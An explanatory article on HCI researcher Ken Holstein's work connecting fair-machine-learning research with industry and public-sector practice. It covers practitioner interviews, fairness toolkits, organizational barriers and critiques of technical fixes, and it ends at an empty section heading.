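# Ken Holstein on connecting responsible-AI research with practice

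## Who is Ken Holstein, and what gap does he want to close?

Ken Holstein (born 1991) is a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design systems that suit them. Much of his work is on responsible AI, meaning research and workplace practice aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems, including unfairness. He wants to close the gap between academic research on fair AI and the places where people build AI systems, work with them and are affected by them.

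Holstein did most of this work as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Human-Computer Interaction Institute in Pittsburgh, and many outdated profiles still list him there. In March 2026 the ETH Board, which governs Switzerland's federal institutes of technology, appointed him to a tenure-track post at EPFL in Lausanne, according to its announcement *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2026). EPFL's *Ken Holstein* page now lists an HCI course under his name.

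Holstein came to AI fairness through psychology and education. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Ken Holstein* page, he earned a first degree in psychology at the University of Pittsburgh, then a master's and a doctorate in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon. As a doctoral student, he designed Lumilo, a smart-glasses app that alerts teachers in real time to situations that their pupils' tutoring software may handle badly. Teachers had considerable influence on its design. During a summer internship at Microsoft Research, he began a study of how commercial teams deal with unfairness in their products. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) published it as *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, based on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 people. All four of his co-authors worked at Microsoft Research.

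At Carnegie Mellon he directed the CoALA Lab (Co-Augmentation, Co-Learning, and Collaborative AI). An undated Federation of American Scientists profile, *Ken Holstein*, says his research aims at "more participatory, worker-centered, and community-driven approaches to AI design and evaluation." On an undated Seoul National University page, he writes that he wants systems to elevate people's expertise and on-the-ground knowledge rather than diminish it. In *Emerging Trends in HCI with Ken Holstein*, an undated interview with a student, he says he sees more failures than successes when organizations bring AI into social work, teaching or health care. He says his group wants to learn what happened with "the last 30 technology deployments" before it builds another.

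Fairness is only one part of this program. An undated slide deck, the CMU CoALA Lab's *Overview of Current Research*, divides the lab's work into human-AI complementarity (how people and AI systems can strengthen each other's abilities), participatory design and prototyping, and support for AI fairness in practice. The ETH Board's 2026 description of his research covers complementarity and education but not fairness.

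Holstein criticizes how companies handle fairness, and companies pay for some of his research, though this is not evidence of bias. His statement for Seoul National University lists funding from Microsoft Research, Google Research, Amazon Research and Apple, as well as public bodies such as the National Science Foundation. The largest grant on Carnegie Mellon University's page, $350,193, came from the consulting firm PwC for work on responsible AI practice at the earliest stages of a project.

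### Fair machine learning around 2018

Machine learning systems learn patterns from past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. By the mid-2010s, journalists and researchers had documented a series of cases in which these systems treated groups of people differently. For example, one search engine showed advertisements for arrest records when people searched for names common among African Americans. Computer scientists responded with fair machine learning, or fair ML, a research field that defines fairness statistically and builds algorithms to measure or improve it. The field soon had many definitions of fairness, and in 2018 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a tutorial titled "21 fairness definitions and their politics."

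For example, a hypothetical bank uses a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and an all-knowing observer can tell who would repay if given a loan.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 350 | 450 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 150 | 50 |
| Would default, approved | 120 | 50 | 150 |
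| Would default, refused | 80 | 450 | 350 |

The model is right about 800 people in each group, so its accuracy is 80% for both. But among people who would have repaid, the bank wrongly refuses 80 of 800 (10%) in group A and 150 of 500 (30%) in group B. A good borrower from group B is therefore three times as likely to be turned away. This 20-point difference is a disparity in error rates. Equality of opportunity, a well-known definition of fairness that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro named in 2016, requires the difference to be zero.

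De-biasing means changing the data, the model or its outputs to reduce a measured disparity of this kind. Here the bank could lower the score that group B needs for approval. The last column shows a possible result, in which the bank wrongly refuses 10% of good borrowers in both groups. It also approves 100 more people who will default, which harms the bank and perhaps the borrowers.

By another reasonable measure, the adjustment has made things worse. Of the people the bank refuses in group A, half would have defaulted. In group B, the share was 75% before the adjustment and is now 87.5%, so the gap between the groups has grown. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who later worked with Holstein's lab on child welfare, proved in 2017 that when groups differ in how often an outcome occurs, an imperfect model cannot in general satisfy several plausible definitions of fairness at once.

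The table also leaves a lot out. A real bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot fill in two of the four rows. It may not know who belongs to which group, and someone had to decide that A and B were the groups to compare. Defaults depend partly on the terms the bank offered. Loan officers may ignore the model, or overrule it more readily for some customers than others. Error rates also have no bearing on whether the bank should use a model for this decision at all.

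By late 2018, developers could use ready-made software for much of this arithmetic. Several fairness toolkits, which are software packages of fairness metrics and de-biasing algorithms, had just appeared or were on the way. They included Aequitas, an audit toolkit from the Data Science for Social Good program, and products from Accenture and IBM. Google had also released the What-If Tool for probing models without writing code. Later studies often deal with IBM's AI Fairness 360 and with Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. Holstein and colleagues acknowledged that toolmakers were testing some prototypes with intended users, but complained that available algorithms often seemed to shape the first designs more than practitioners' actual problems did. This was still an impression, and they conducted their own study to find out what practitioners needed.

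Holstein and his colleagues use "practitioner" broadly to mean anyone in any role on a team that builds products or services using machine learning, so the term includes the bank's product manager as well as its data scientist. Affected communities are the people whose lives an AI system changes, whether or not they use it, such as the refused applicant and the applicant's family. Holstein and colleagues call unfairness "fundamentally sociotechnical," meaning that it arises from people, institutions and technology together and that nobody can fix it by changing the technology alone. Techno-solutionism is the opposite habit of assuming that a technical product can solve a social problem. A clear example would be a bank that bought a toolkit, reduced the 20-point gap to zero and declared its lending fair.

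### The public-sector interviews that came first

When Holstein and his co-authors wrote up their study, they knew of only one earlier investigation of what machine learning practitioners needed to build fairer systems. In that study, *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people in late 2016 who built, commissioned or managed predictive models for governments in five OECD countries other than the United States. The interviews covered taxation, policing, child protection and prisons, among other fields. The researchers suspected that their colleagues in computer science were building fairness tools in isolation from users and settings, and they wanted to know whether government offices could use such tools with little adjustment.

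The modelers' accounts suggested that the answer was no. One police modeler was trying to predict where human trafficking would occur. A tip-off had sent investigators to car washes, the cases they found there went into the data, and the team ended up with "models that tell us where car washes are." Someone had to know how the data came about to fix this, and equalizing error rates between groups would not have been enough. In a justice ministry, a modeler had left race out of a system to predict reoffending. A senior academic had asked why, given how predictive race was. The modeler's reason was that the ministry's data recorded convictions, not offenses. If courts convict some groups more readily, a model that learns from convictions will reproduce that disparity in its predictions.

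Other difficulties involved colleagues. A modeler who predicted car accidents had 40 million records and very few crashes, so the model looked almost 100% accurate and delighted senior managers, but only 20% of its warnings were correct. In another police force, motorcycle officers happily followed a model's directions, but helicopter pilots resented being directed because they were used to choosing their own course. A prediction's effect on the public depends on which of these people receives it, which a fairness metric calculated from the model's outputs does not measure.

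These officials had also worked out their own remedies for ethical problems, most of them social. One police force asked its ethics committee how to use a ranked list of vulnerable victims, and the committee told it to work down the list in order. In a national policing project, local intelligence officers corrected the crime maps using information the model lacked, such as the fact that the council had just changed the locks on a building. The organizations thought these remedies worked, but Veale and colleagues point out that nobody had shown this mathematically. The remedies were also fragile. One manager called a modeler "the single point of failure for the entire force," and interviewees worried that poorer agencies would buy the software without the habits that kept it in check.

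Veale and colleagues found interviewees by whatever route they could and did not aim for a representative sample. They spoke to each person once and took notes instead of recording, since public bodies commonly forbid taping. This kind of evidence can show that a problem exists, but it can hardly show how common it is. The researchers also didn't interview the people affected, such as taxpayers, families or prisoners. They therefore anticipated Holstein's interest in practitioners much more than his interest in affected communities.

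Holstein and colleagues applied the same approach to industry. They saw the two groups as near opposites, since the public servants had often thought hard about fairness but were fairly new to machine learning, while people in technology companies tended to know machine learning well but be new to fairness. The researchers also added a survey to get some idea of how widespread the problems were.

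### Three positions, and how far they are his

Holstein's work has become associated with three positions. Research on responsible AI should start with the needs of practitioners and affected people, rather than the methods researchers already have. Tools alone cannot fix problems caused by how an organization works. Workers and affected communities should take part early in AI development, while a team can still reconsider what to build.

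Almost all of the relevant papers are joint work, so the views in them may not be Holstein's alone. In this part of computer science, the first author has usually led the paper, and a supervisor's name often comes last. Holstein is first of five authors on the 2018 study but usually further down the list on later papers. The reference list of *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) includes two examples. Anna Kawakami is first and Holstein last on a 2024 guidebook for public agencies considering AI proposals, and Ji-Youn Jung is first and Holstein sixth of seven on a 2025 paper about choosing which AI products to build. Holstein and Haiyi Zhu jointly supervised Kawakami's doctorate, and EPFL lists her among five of his students who finished in 2026.

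A supervisor may contribute a paper's central idea, funding, or comments on a draft, and the order of names doesn't show which. Holstein's name on a joint paper is good evidence that he accepts its claims but weak evidence that he thought of them first. Credit for the findings therefore belongs to the lead authors and their colleagues, and the statements Holstein makes alone are better sources for his own opinions.

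In *Emerging Trends in HCI with Ken Holstein*, Holstein says that his projects begin by talking to workers, developers, supervisors and the people whom the decisions affect. He also favors stepping in early because organizations write their policies around the technology they have, and systems become "more entrenched and difficult to change." In *Designing for complementarity in AI-augmented work*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, he argues that AI systems for workers are often missed opportunities to complement what those workers can do. He describes efforts to do better that start at problem formulation, when a team turns a real-world aim into a task that a model can be trained on.

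Holstein and colleagues first stated the position on tools in a milder form than the slogan. They wrote in a paper that technical research "must go hand-in-hand" with work on organizational processes, policies and education. Most of that paper explains which new tools practitioners would like.

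## What did practitioners need that research was not giving them?

By 2018, fair ML researchers had many methods for correcting a model when the dataset was fixed and each person's group was recorded. Those conditions often didn't hold for the practitioners Holstein and colleagues interviewed. Much of the help they wanted was with other parts of the job, such as deciding what data to collect or finding out whom a product was failing.

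### The interviews and the survey

The study appeared in 2019 at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. The researchers interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 large companies. They first spoke with six product managers for half an hour each, then with 29 people from 19 other teams for 40 to 60 minutes each. The teams' products included chatbots, web search, image captioning and tutoring software.

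The researchers struggled to recruit participants. They looked for news stories about unfair products and wrote to the teams responsible. They also emailed contacts at more than 30 companies and asked everyone to pass the invitation on (snowball sampling). Many people declined, some because they feared their company's name would reach the press, and some because they distrusted researchers, who they thought had gained from attacking products without helping to improve them.

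The main interviews followed a product through its development. At each stage, the interviewer asked about a time when the team had run into a fairness problem. The interviewee then imagined returning to that moment with a magical oracle that could answer any question, and said what they would ask it. Finally, the interviewer asked how the team currently tried to answer that question. The researchers hoped the oracle would free people to ask for more than they thought somebody could already build.

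One engineer who worked on automated essay scoring described a sampling problem. To score African American students fairly, the model needed examples of their high-scoring essays, which were rare in the data. The engineer wanted to know how to find more of them without paying people to score every essay first. A de-biasing algorithm that starts from a finished dataset can't help find those essays.

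The researchers then based an anonymous online survey on the interview themes and analyzed the answers of 267 practitioners. People skipped questions that did not apply to them, so many of the percentages describe only part of the sample. The counts below are approximate, and "very useful" includes "extremely useful."

| Survey answer | Share | Who the share refers to | People |
|---|---|---|---|
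| Team considers fairness when collecting or curating data | 58% | The 65% whose teams had some control over data | 101 of 174 |
| Team tried to fix an issue by collecting more training data | 73% | The 21% whose teams had tried to fix an issue | 41 of 56 |
| Tools for auditing without individual demographics would be very useful | 70% | The 69% who saw the question | 129 of 184 |
| Help with identifying the relevant groups would be very useful | 62% | The 80% who saw the question | 132 of 214 |
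| Tools for predicting the side effects of a fix would be very useful | 71% | Not stated | Probably under 60 |

### Collecting data or correcting a model

Most fair ML research treated the training data as fixed and looked for a better algorithm, but many interviewees said their teams turned to the data first. This makes sense, since a company can often get more data, while an academic working with a public dataset usually can't. The 73% in the table represents only about 41 people, or 15% of everyone surveyed, because few respondents belonged to teams that had tried to fix anything.

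Teams also had no settled way of collecting data. A software engineer called the team's practices "almost like the wild west," and a data scientist said the team took in whatever was available. Teams disagreed about when to collect new data. A product manager for an image captioner treated it as the default remedy, while a developer on another captioning team called it a last resort because of the cost. Hardly anyone knew how much data would be enough. The product manager described the method as "hope and trial and error," and a developer on the same team said the first estimate was often wrong and it could take two weeks to find out.

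### Missing demographics and unknown groups

Many teams did not know which groups their users belonged to. In American schools, for example, district policies and a federal privacy law typically stop software companies from recording pupils' race or gender.

Some teams tried using coarser information, such as the demographics of a whole school, but soon gave up for lack of time and money. They would have had trouble even with more of both because, as one interviewee pointed out, a company may know a school's overall make-up without knowing that only the gifted students use its product. A team working on automated hiring instead built a tool, nicknamed the "SETHtimator," that estimated people's sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses, but then decided against using it. Interviewees worried that such estimates would have biases of their own, so the tools that produced them would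 also need auditing.

Even with complete records, teams would still have had to work out which groups to compare. A technical director said that people start with ethnicity and gender, but that for software that grades writing, it might matter more whether the writer is a native speaker. The relevant groups depend on the product, and a team may not know enough to identify or help them. One image-recognition system worked well on celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others. The obvious remedy was to add pictures, but the developer, who knew what Beyoncé looked like, did not know what the missing Taiwanese celebrities looked like and so could not choose the right photographs.

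Teams often heard about failures from customers or the press. About half of respondents (51%) said that finding serious problems only after release, despite running user studies, described their team very accurately. Among the roughly 86 people whose teams had found no fairness problems, 55% thought undetected ones probably or definitely existed.

### Judging a whole product

Error rates suit a model that makes one decision about each person, such as whether to grant a loan. A search engine or chatbot makes no such decision, and its effect on people depends on what they type and what they expect. One web search team found that an image search for "CEO" returned mostly white men and experimented with ways to vary the results. Many people in user studies objected because they saw image search as a window onto society and thought it unethical for the company to manipulate the view. The team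 could not have learned this from its ranking model's error rates.

A manager working on learning software compared the software to a medical treatment and wanted to measure its effect on different groups of pupils. Others asked for ways to simulate students or long conversations to look for harm before release. Holstein and colleagues give no survey figure for this need, so it is the least well supported of their main points, though the examples are persuasive.

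### The female doctors labeled as nurses

Two interviewees from an image-captioning team described a problem that shows how different a practical fix can be from a de-biasing algorithm. The team tested the captioner on images designed to reveal possible biases and found that it often labeled female doctors as nurses. They traced this to imbalances in the training data. The model probably learned to use gender as a clue, because if most of the women in hospital clothing in the training photographs are nurses, "nurse" is usually a good guess for a woman dressed that way.

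The team had the captioner write "healthcare professional" wherever it would have written "doctor" or "nurse." The team could instead have collected more photographs of female doctors or retrained the model to equalize its errors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team tests 100 photographs of female doctors and 100 of male doctors, and the captioner labels 30 of the women and 5 of the men as nurses, a gap of 25 percentage points. After the change, all 200 captions are correct, but the model itself is unchanged. An audit of the captions would find nothing wrong, even though the 25-point gap remains in the model's internal predictions.

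The fix was easy and stopped the insulting captions, but it also made captions vaguer for everyone, including blind users who might want to know which person in a picture is the doctor. If the model still uses gender to guess occupations, it may make the same mistake with pilots or managers. Whether the fix was worthwhile depends on what people use the captions for, and Holstein and colleagues don't report whether the team asked them.

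Larger fixes also had side effects. A developer on this team recalled changes to data and models that improved the fairness metrics but made the product worse for some users, who noticed that it behaved differently. Several teams feared this and made only small local patches, such as censoring particular outputs, but some of those patches harmed other groups of users.

The survey seems to support this worry, since 71% of those asked wanted tools to predict side effects, but that is probably fewer than 60 people. The researchers asked about fixes only if a respondent's team had already found a problem, which left about 82 people.

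### From stated needs to a research agenda

Holstein and colleagues used these findings to recommend what researchers should work on, and warned that tools would have to be accompanied by organizational change. Some of the findings support such recommendations regardless of how the interviewees were recruited. For example, a team that cannot legally record race cannot use a method that requires everyone's race, and a handful of such cases is enough to show that the problem exists.

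Using the study to rank priorities is harder. The authors warned that they may have recruited unusually motivated people, since they sought out teams that had received bad publicity and relied on referrals. They suggested reading the results as barriers that practitioners face even when they want to improve fairness. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't show that there is much demand for better tools. Only 21% of survey respondents said that their team prioritized fairness "a lot" or "a great deal," and 36% said "not at all."

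The ratings of possible tools are weak evidence too. Every tool for which the paper reports a rating won a majority, from 52% to 71%, but respondents could call a hypothetical tool very useful without choosing between tools or giving up working time to learn one. The researchers also drew the answer options from their interviews, although people could add comments. The survey used another snowball sample, so it cannot establish how common a need is across the industry, although the researchers described it as a way to validate the findings on a broader population. The paper also gives both 65% and 25% as the share of respondents whose teams had some control over data collection, without explaining the difference.

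The most serious gap is that the researchers interviewed nobody who represented the people the products affect. They concluded that research should match the needs of those who "affect and are affected by" machine learning, but they asked only the first group. The two groups can want different things. The data scientist who described the SETHtimator said a reliable version would be "super useful," but a job applicant might not want a company to guess their ethnicity from their name at all.

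Later evidence suggests that practitioners do not represent the public well. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 survey by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which a representative sample of Americans gave transparency, accountability and privacy more weight than AI practitioners did. *Measuring the Immeasurable*, Smith's 2025 dissertation on recommender systems, notes that researchers still rarely involve users in setting fairness goals. The 2019 study is therefore best read as a list of obstacles inside companies, and it cannot establish which harms matter most.

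### What had changed by 2025

Practitioners have become more aware of AI fairness and ethics. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many developers had never thought of fairness as part of their work, and those who tested for it improvised. Since 2023, more have described established in-house tests. Some of the best evidence comes from Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and heard that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Holstein, Wallach and Wortman Vaughan are among the review's authors, so it is not an independent check on the 2019 paper. The review is also limited by the methods used in the field, since 106 of the 161 papers used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

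Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) give a less encouraging picture in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. They interviewed 26 people with projects in 23 countries and left fairness out of the invitation to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Eleven had no technique for promoting fairness. Seven used techniques that worked on the data and two used techniques that worked on the model, which fits the 2019 finding that practitioners turn to the data first. One thought a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. Nine of the 26 had titles such as researcher or professor, so the group does not closely match the product teams of 2019. Still, the contrast suggests that the earlier recruitment made the industry look more interested in fairness than it was.

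Missing demographic data remain a problem, but researchers are now working on it. By 2025, there were enough methods for handling incomplete records that Wang, Yin and colleagues could survey them in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) proposes building artificial records from separate datasets that overlap. For instance, if one dataset links income to postcode and another links postcode to ethnicity, a tester could generate realistic records containing all three and run the model on them. In the paper's experiments, fairness metrics calculated on such data were consistent with those from real data. The method depends on the overlapping data reflecting who actually uses the product, so it would still have trouble with the school where only gifted students use it.

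Deciding which groups to consider has become harder in some products. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues held interviews in 2022 with 11 people who built recommender systems at seven big technology companies. These practitioners faced thousands of user groups, with too little data on most of them to compare results. They typically wrote more than five new fairness metrics per project and still found "hidden" biases after launch. All of their companies had a fairness team by then, which was a change, but that team usually got involved only after the model was live.

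Practitioners working with large language models still complain that the available tools don't fit their products. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who tested systems built on these models for stereotyping and similar harms. All 12 had rejected publicly available tests because the tests were not specific enough to their products, and many built their own. One had to write tests for workplace situations because the existing ones dealt with casual chat. Half were uneasy about using public benchmarks because a model may have seen the answers in training, a worry that Holstein and colleagues did not report in 2019. Recruiting practitioners had not become easier, and the researchers got only one interview from cold emails to 73 of them.

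Other interview studies found similar problems. The 22 practitioners interviewed for *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) found definitions of fairness hard to apply and lacked tools that suited industry. In *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Burke and Fiesler interviewed 21 fairness experts and found that competing interests and a lack of power or access led people to settle for evaluations that were good enough. Of the 26 people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed, 16 left fairness out of the decision when it competed with performance, usability or deadlines.

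## Why does he say that better tools are not enough?

A fairness toolkit can measure a gap between groups, but a team still needs time to investigate it and someone with the authority to act on it. In their 2019 paper, Holstein and his co-authors called for changes to organizations, policy and education alongside technical research, but most of the detail comes from later studies that Wesley Deng and Anna Kawakami led at Carnegie Mellon.

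### The 2019 tutorial

Holstein, Wallach and colleagues presented some of the findings in *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic ‘fairness’ into practice*, a tutorial at the 2019 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Holstein spoke mainly about the support that practitioners lacked. He ended by arguing that researchers should design together with practitioners, and quoted an interviewee who wanted researchers to join product groups instead of "sitting outside of the problem and critiquing it." In a footnote to the slide, he added that outside critiques can still have a great effect.

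The tutorial's material on organizations came mostly from Henriette Cramer, who described an attempt at Spotify to give product teams a checklist of possible biases. Her team combined several published frameworks into a list that covered everything from duplicate data to gaps in a team's own knowledge. The checklist was useful for teaching but less so for daily work, because it did not help a team decide which problems mattered most for its product. Cramer also stressed ownership, since the people who find a problem may not control the data or the model that causes it. Her closing line is the tutorial's plainest statement that better tools are not enough: "organizational work is as crucial as advanced ML-methods."

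### What practitioners did with the toolkits

Three years later, in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched people work with Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Earlier researchers had mostly asked practitioners for their opinions of toolkits. Holstein was the sixth of seven authors.

Participants received data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools, including grades, sex, address and parents' jobs. Each spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to predict future performance, so that teachers could decide who should get extra tutoring. In an hour-long interview afterwards, they explored both toolkits for about half an hour, chose one, and tried to find and reduce unfairness in their model while thinking aloud. The researchers had looked for practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but never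 used a fairness toolkit. Of the 41 who responded to the invitation, 11 finished the study.

Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such attributes. None of the seven considered that other columns might carry the same information. Deletion can also hurt people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that equal numbers of girls and boys have a midyear mark of 10, and that the girls usually finish with 12 and the boys with 9. A model that has no information about sex predicts 10.5 for all of them. If the school tutors only students with a prediction below 10, the boys who are about to fall behind get no help.

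Seven participants set out to predict a number, such as a grade (a regression problem). Five of them switched to classification, which means sorting people into categories, because the toolkits had more support for it. This could matter to the school, because a pass-or-fail prediction puts a pupil who will narrowly fail in the same category as one who is far behind, and teachers with few tutoring hours need to tell them apart. Only two participants objected to changing the task to suit the software. Most then copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason through what a particular metric or sensitive attribute would imply.

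Much of what participants wanted from the toolkits had little to do with better algorithms. Ten of the 11 said a toolkit had to fit into the software they already used. Several wanted charts they could show to managers, or wished they could ask education and legal experts about the data before building anything. Deng's team also ran a survey, in which 32 of 39 people gave learning about fairness concepts as a likely reason to explore a toolkit. The survey was small, with 56 people completing at least one section and only 21 finishing.

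Deng and colleagues attribute the misuse largely to time pressure at work. Of the 24 survey respondents who answered the question, 14 said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem, and one interviewee said that "there is always a time constraint in the real work." But participants were also rushed during the study, with about half an hour to get to know two toolkits. Survey respondents were also split on whether their organization would give them enough time and resources (11 said yes and 10 said no). Time pressure probably explains the copied code better than the deleted columns, which seem to reflect a gap in knowledge.

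Some of these results are therefore reasons to build better tools. A toolkit could support regression properly and warn users who delete a sensitive column. The researchers recommend warnings, checklists and guidance for particular uses. They also say that busy people will ignore a toolkit that takes too long to learn, but that one that is too easy to use encourages carelessness. Designers can't solve this problem alone, because the right balance depends on how much time and training employers provide. Only five of 31 respondents said their organization had a defined process for fairness work.

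### Bridging between roles

In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) shifted their focus from individuals to teams. Their interviews and five workshops involved 23 people at 17 companies, including data scientists, designers and product managers. All 23 had already worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles, so the group was more committed than most.

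"Bridging" is the researchers' word for helping people in different roles understand one another. Data scientists tended to judge fairness by a model's outputs. Designers and product managers knew more about customers' concerns but sometimes struggled to turn them into tests. One product manager used some regular staff meetings for joint evaluations, where the whole team reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives for its intended uses. A data scientist in health care worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through realistic situations. An engineer who kept getting the same questions from colleagues wrote a crash course in her spare time, and it became standard training for new employees.

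Most of this labor went unrewarded. It usually fell outside job descriptions, and most of the companies did not count it in annual evaluations. Colleagues also underestimated it. When one designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether the last one hadn't already given them the answer. The engineer who wrote the crash course was frustrated that others dodged responsibility, but as a woman of color she felt uncomfortable lecturing everyone about fairness. Companies that work this way depend on a few volunteers, much as the police force in Veale and colleagues' interviews depended on a single modeler. Deng's team recommended that companies include such work in performance targets, but warned that fairness is hard to express as a target.

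### Fairness questions on a privacy form

"Piggybacking" means attaching fairness work to something the organization already requires or values. In one example, a data scientist wrote checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company rejected them several times. It already required every team to complete a ten-question privacy impact assessment before launching a product or feature, so a teammate suggested adding questions about machine learning fairness to that form. The data scientist formed an alliance with the privacy team, and the questions were added.

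This small change helped a lot. Nobody had to persuade product teams to fill out the form, since they couldn't launch without it. People from other teams also began contacting the data scientist because they wanted to work on fairness, which gave the data scientist allies for later efforts.

Using an existing form made the arrangement easy but also risky, because a team that sees the form as paperwork will probably treat the new questions the same way. Deng and colleagues warn that piggybacking might lead to performative actions. Privacy and fairness can also conflict, because a privacy reviewer may want the company to hold less personal data, while a fairness test may need each user's race. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted leaders to give fairness its own resources. Smaller companies may not be able to copy the arrangement, since everyone who described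 this tactic worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees.

The biggest weakness is that Deng and colleagues do not report whether an answer on the form ever delayed a launch or changed a product. The case is good evidence that an employee without much power can get a question onto the agenda, but it doesn't show that the company treated its users any better.

Other participants made use of engineers' respect for numbers. One product manager rated features from 1 to 10 and gave a low score to any that lacked a fairness analysis, because engineers "just don't like low scores." Another used a toolkit's metrics to persuade data scientists, but admitted that the numbers left out a lot of what fairness involved.

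### Power over public agencies

In government, even a senior official may be unable to act on a known problem. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people, mostly leaders or developers, at three American agencies. Holstein was one of three senior authors who contributed equally. "Studying up" is the anthropologist Laura Nader's 1972 phrase for research on people who hold power.

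One city had bought a tool that rated the condition of its roads. A council member noticed that the scores favored investment in some of the wealthiest neighborhoods. The city asked the vendor to explain, but the vendor refused, saying the information was proprietary. The city had already found the disparity, so a better fairness metric would have helped little. It needed a contract that required the vendor to explain the scores. But one leader had heard from companies that it was "not profitable to be ethical," and participants feared that vendors would refuse strict terms and sell to someone else.

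People also worried about how the tools' outputs could be used in court. One frontline worker, who had tested a tool that helped decide whether children could return to their families, feared that lawyers would cite a reassuring score against caseworkers who knew of violence in the home. Some agencies' attorneys had advised against building any new decision tools, in case the outputs helped someone sue.

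Inside the agencies, people disagreed about whether the tools were worth having. A tool for scoring the risk of child maltreatment went unused because one director opposed it. The director had been a teenage parent from a minority group and did not believe the tool would have helped their own family. The manager who told this story thought the director was mistaken. Leaders and developers often attributed frontline workers' doubts to ignorance of AI or fear for their jobs, but the workers themselves talked about inconsistent data and the labor of entering it properly. Kawakami and colleagues warn that toolkits that mostly support technical tasks could make this worse by confirming leaders' belief that responsible AI is a job for technical staff.

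The researchers approached 19 agencies, and only three took part. They interviewed just two frontline workers and no vendors, so the account of what vendors want is one-sided.

### A federal center for advice

Kawakami, Holstein and Zhu (2025) wrote a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, *A Federal Center of Excellence to Expand State and Local Government Capacity*. They proposed that the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, extend its existing AI center to state, local, tribal and territorial governments. A small central group of experts from government, universities and nonprofits would train agency employees while those employees worked on real purchases. The experts could help an agency decide what it needed, choose among proposals and draft the contract. Agencies would also share sample contracts and lessons online.

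This responds to a complaint from the interviews, in which a city official said that federal guidelines assumed roles, such as an algorithm auditor, that most cities don't have. It does less to address power. The center would only advise agencies, which would not need its approval, and the memo proposes no new duties for vendors. The same official had wanted federal requirements, because companies could ignore guidelines that nobody enforced. Shared contracts might give agencies a little more bargaining power, since a vendor can't easily go elsewhere if every customer asks for the same terms.

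State and local AI contracts still overwhelmingly lack provisions for transparency, fairness and accountability, according to Kim and Kesari's *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026). The paper analyzed thousands of state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah.

### The critics of technical fixes

Other researchers have made a more general case against treating fairness as a technical problem. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace the trouble to abstraction, the computer scientist's habit of separating a problem from its surroundings so that one solution can serve in many places. They describe five traps:

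- **Framing:** leaving out the people and institutions around a model, such as loan officers who overrule it.
- **Portability:** reusing a solution in a setting that it does not suit.
- **Formalism:** expecting a mathematical definition to capture everything that fairness means.
- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how a new technology changes the behavior of the people around it.
- **Solutionism:** failing to consider that the best answer may involve no technology.

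The practitioners who copied example code into the tutoring task risked the portability trap. The task itself came close to solutionism because, as Deng's team acknowledged, it left little room to ask whether a school should use a model to allocate tutoring.

Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, examined the toolkits themselves. They searched the web as a practitioner might, picked 27 AI ethics toolkits from 57 candidates, and analyzed what work users of each toolkit were meant to do. Many presented ethics as a social matter that needed a wide range of people, but offered technical tasks for an individual engineer. Few included advice on involving anyone else or on dealing with power inside a company. The think-aloud sessions add evidence of how people use the toolkits, which this study of documents cannot show.

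Holstein shares most of this diagnosis. The 2022 toolkit paper lists the solutionism trap among the dangers designers should guard against, and Michael Madaio is an author of both *Seeing Like a Toolkit* and the 2023 study of bridging. The critics also see a role for design. Selbst and colleagues want technical designers to focus on process rather than solutions and to include social actors in their models. Wong and colleagues worry that the toolkit format itself encourages solutionism, but they still recommend improvements because people already use toolkits widely.

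The main difference is how much Holstein and his collaborators still expect from design. Their papers usually end with ideas for new tools and processes, many of which address how organizations work. A future toolkit might produce reports for managers, put engineers in touch with outside experts, or prompt teams to ask "should we build ML in the first place?" The lab's 2024 guidebook for public agencies is another such tool. A strict critic could reply that this repeats the old habit of offering software when the problem is a lack of power.

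### Whether such tools excuse weak practice

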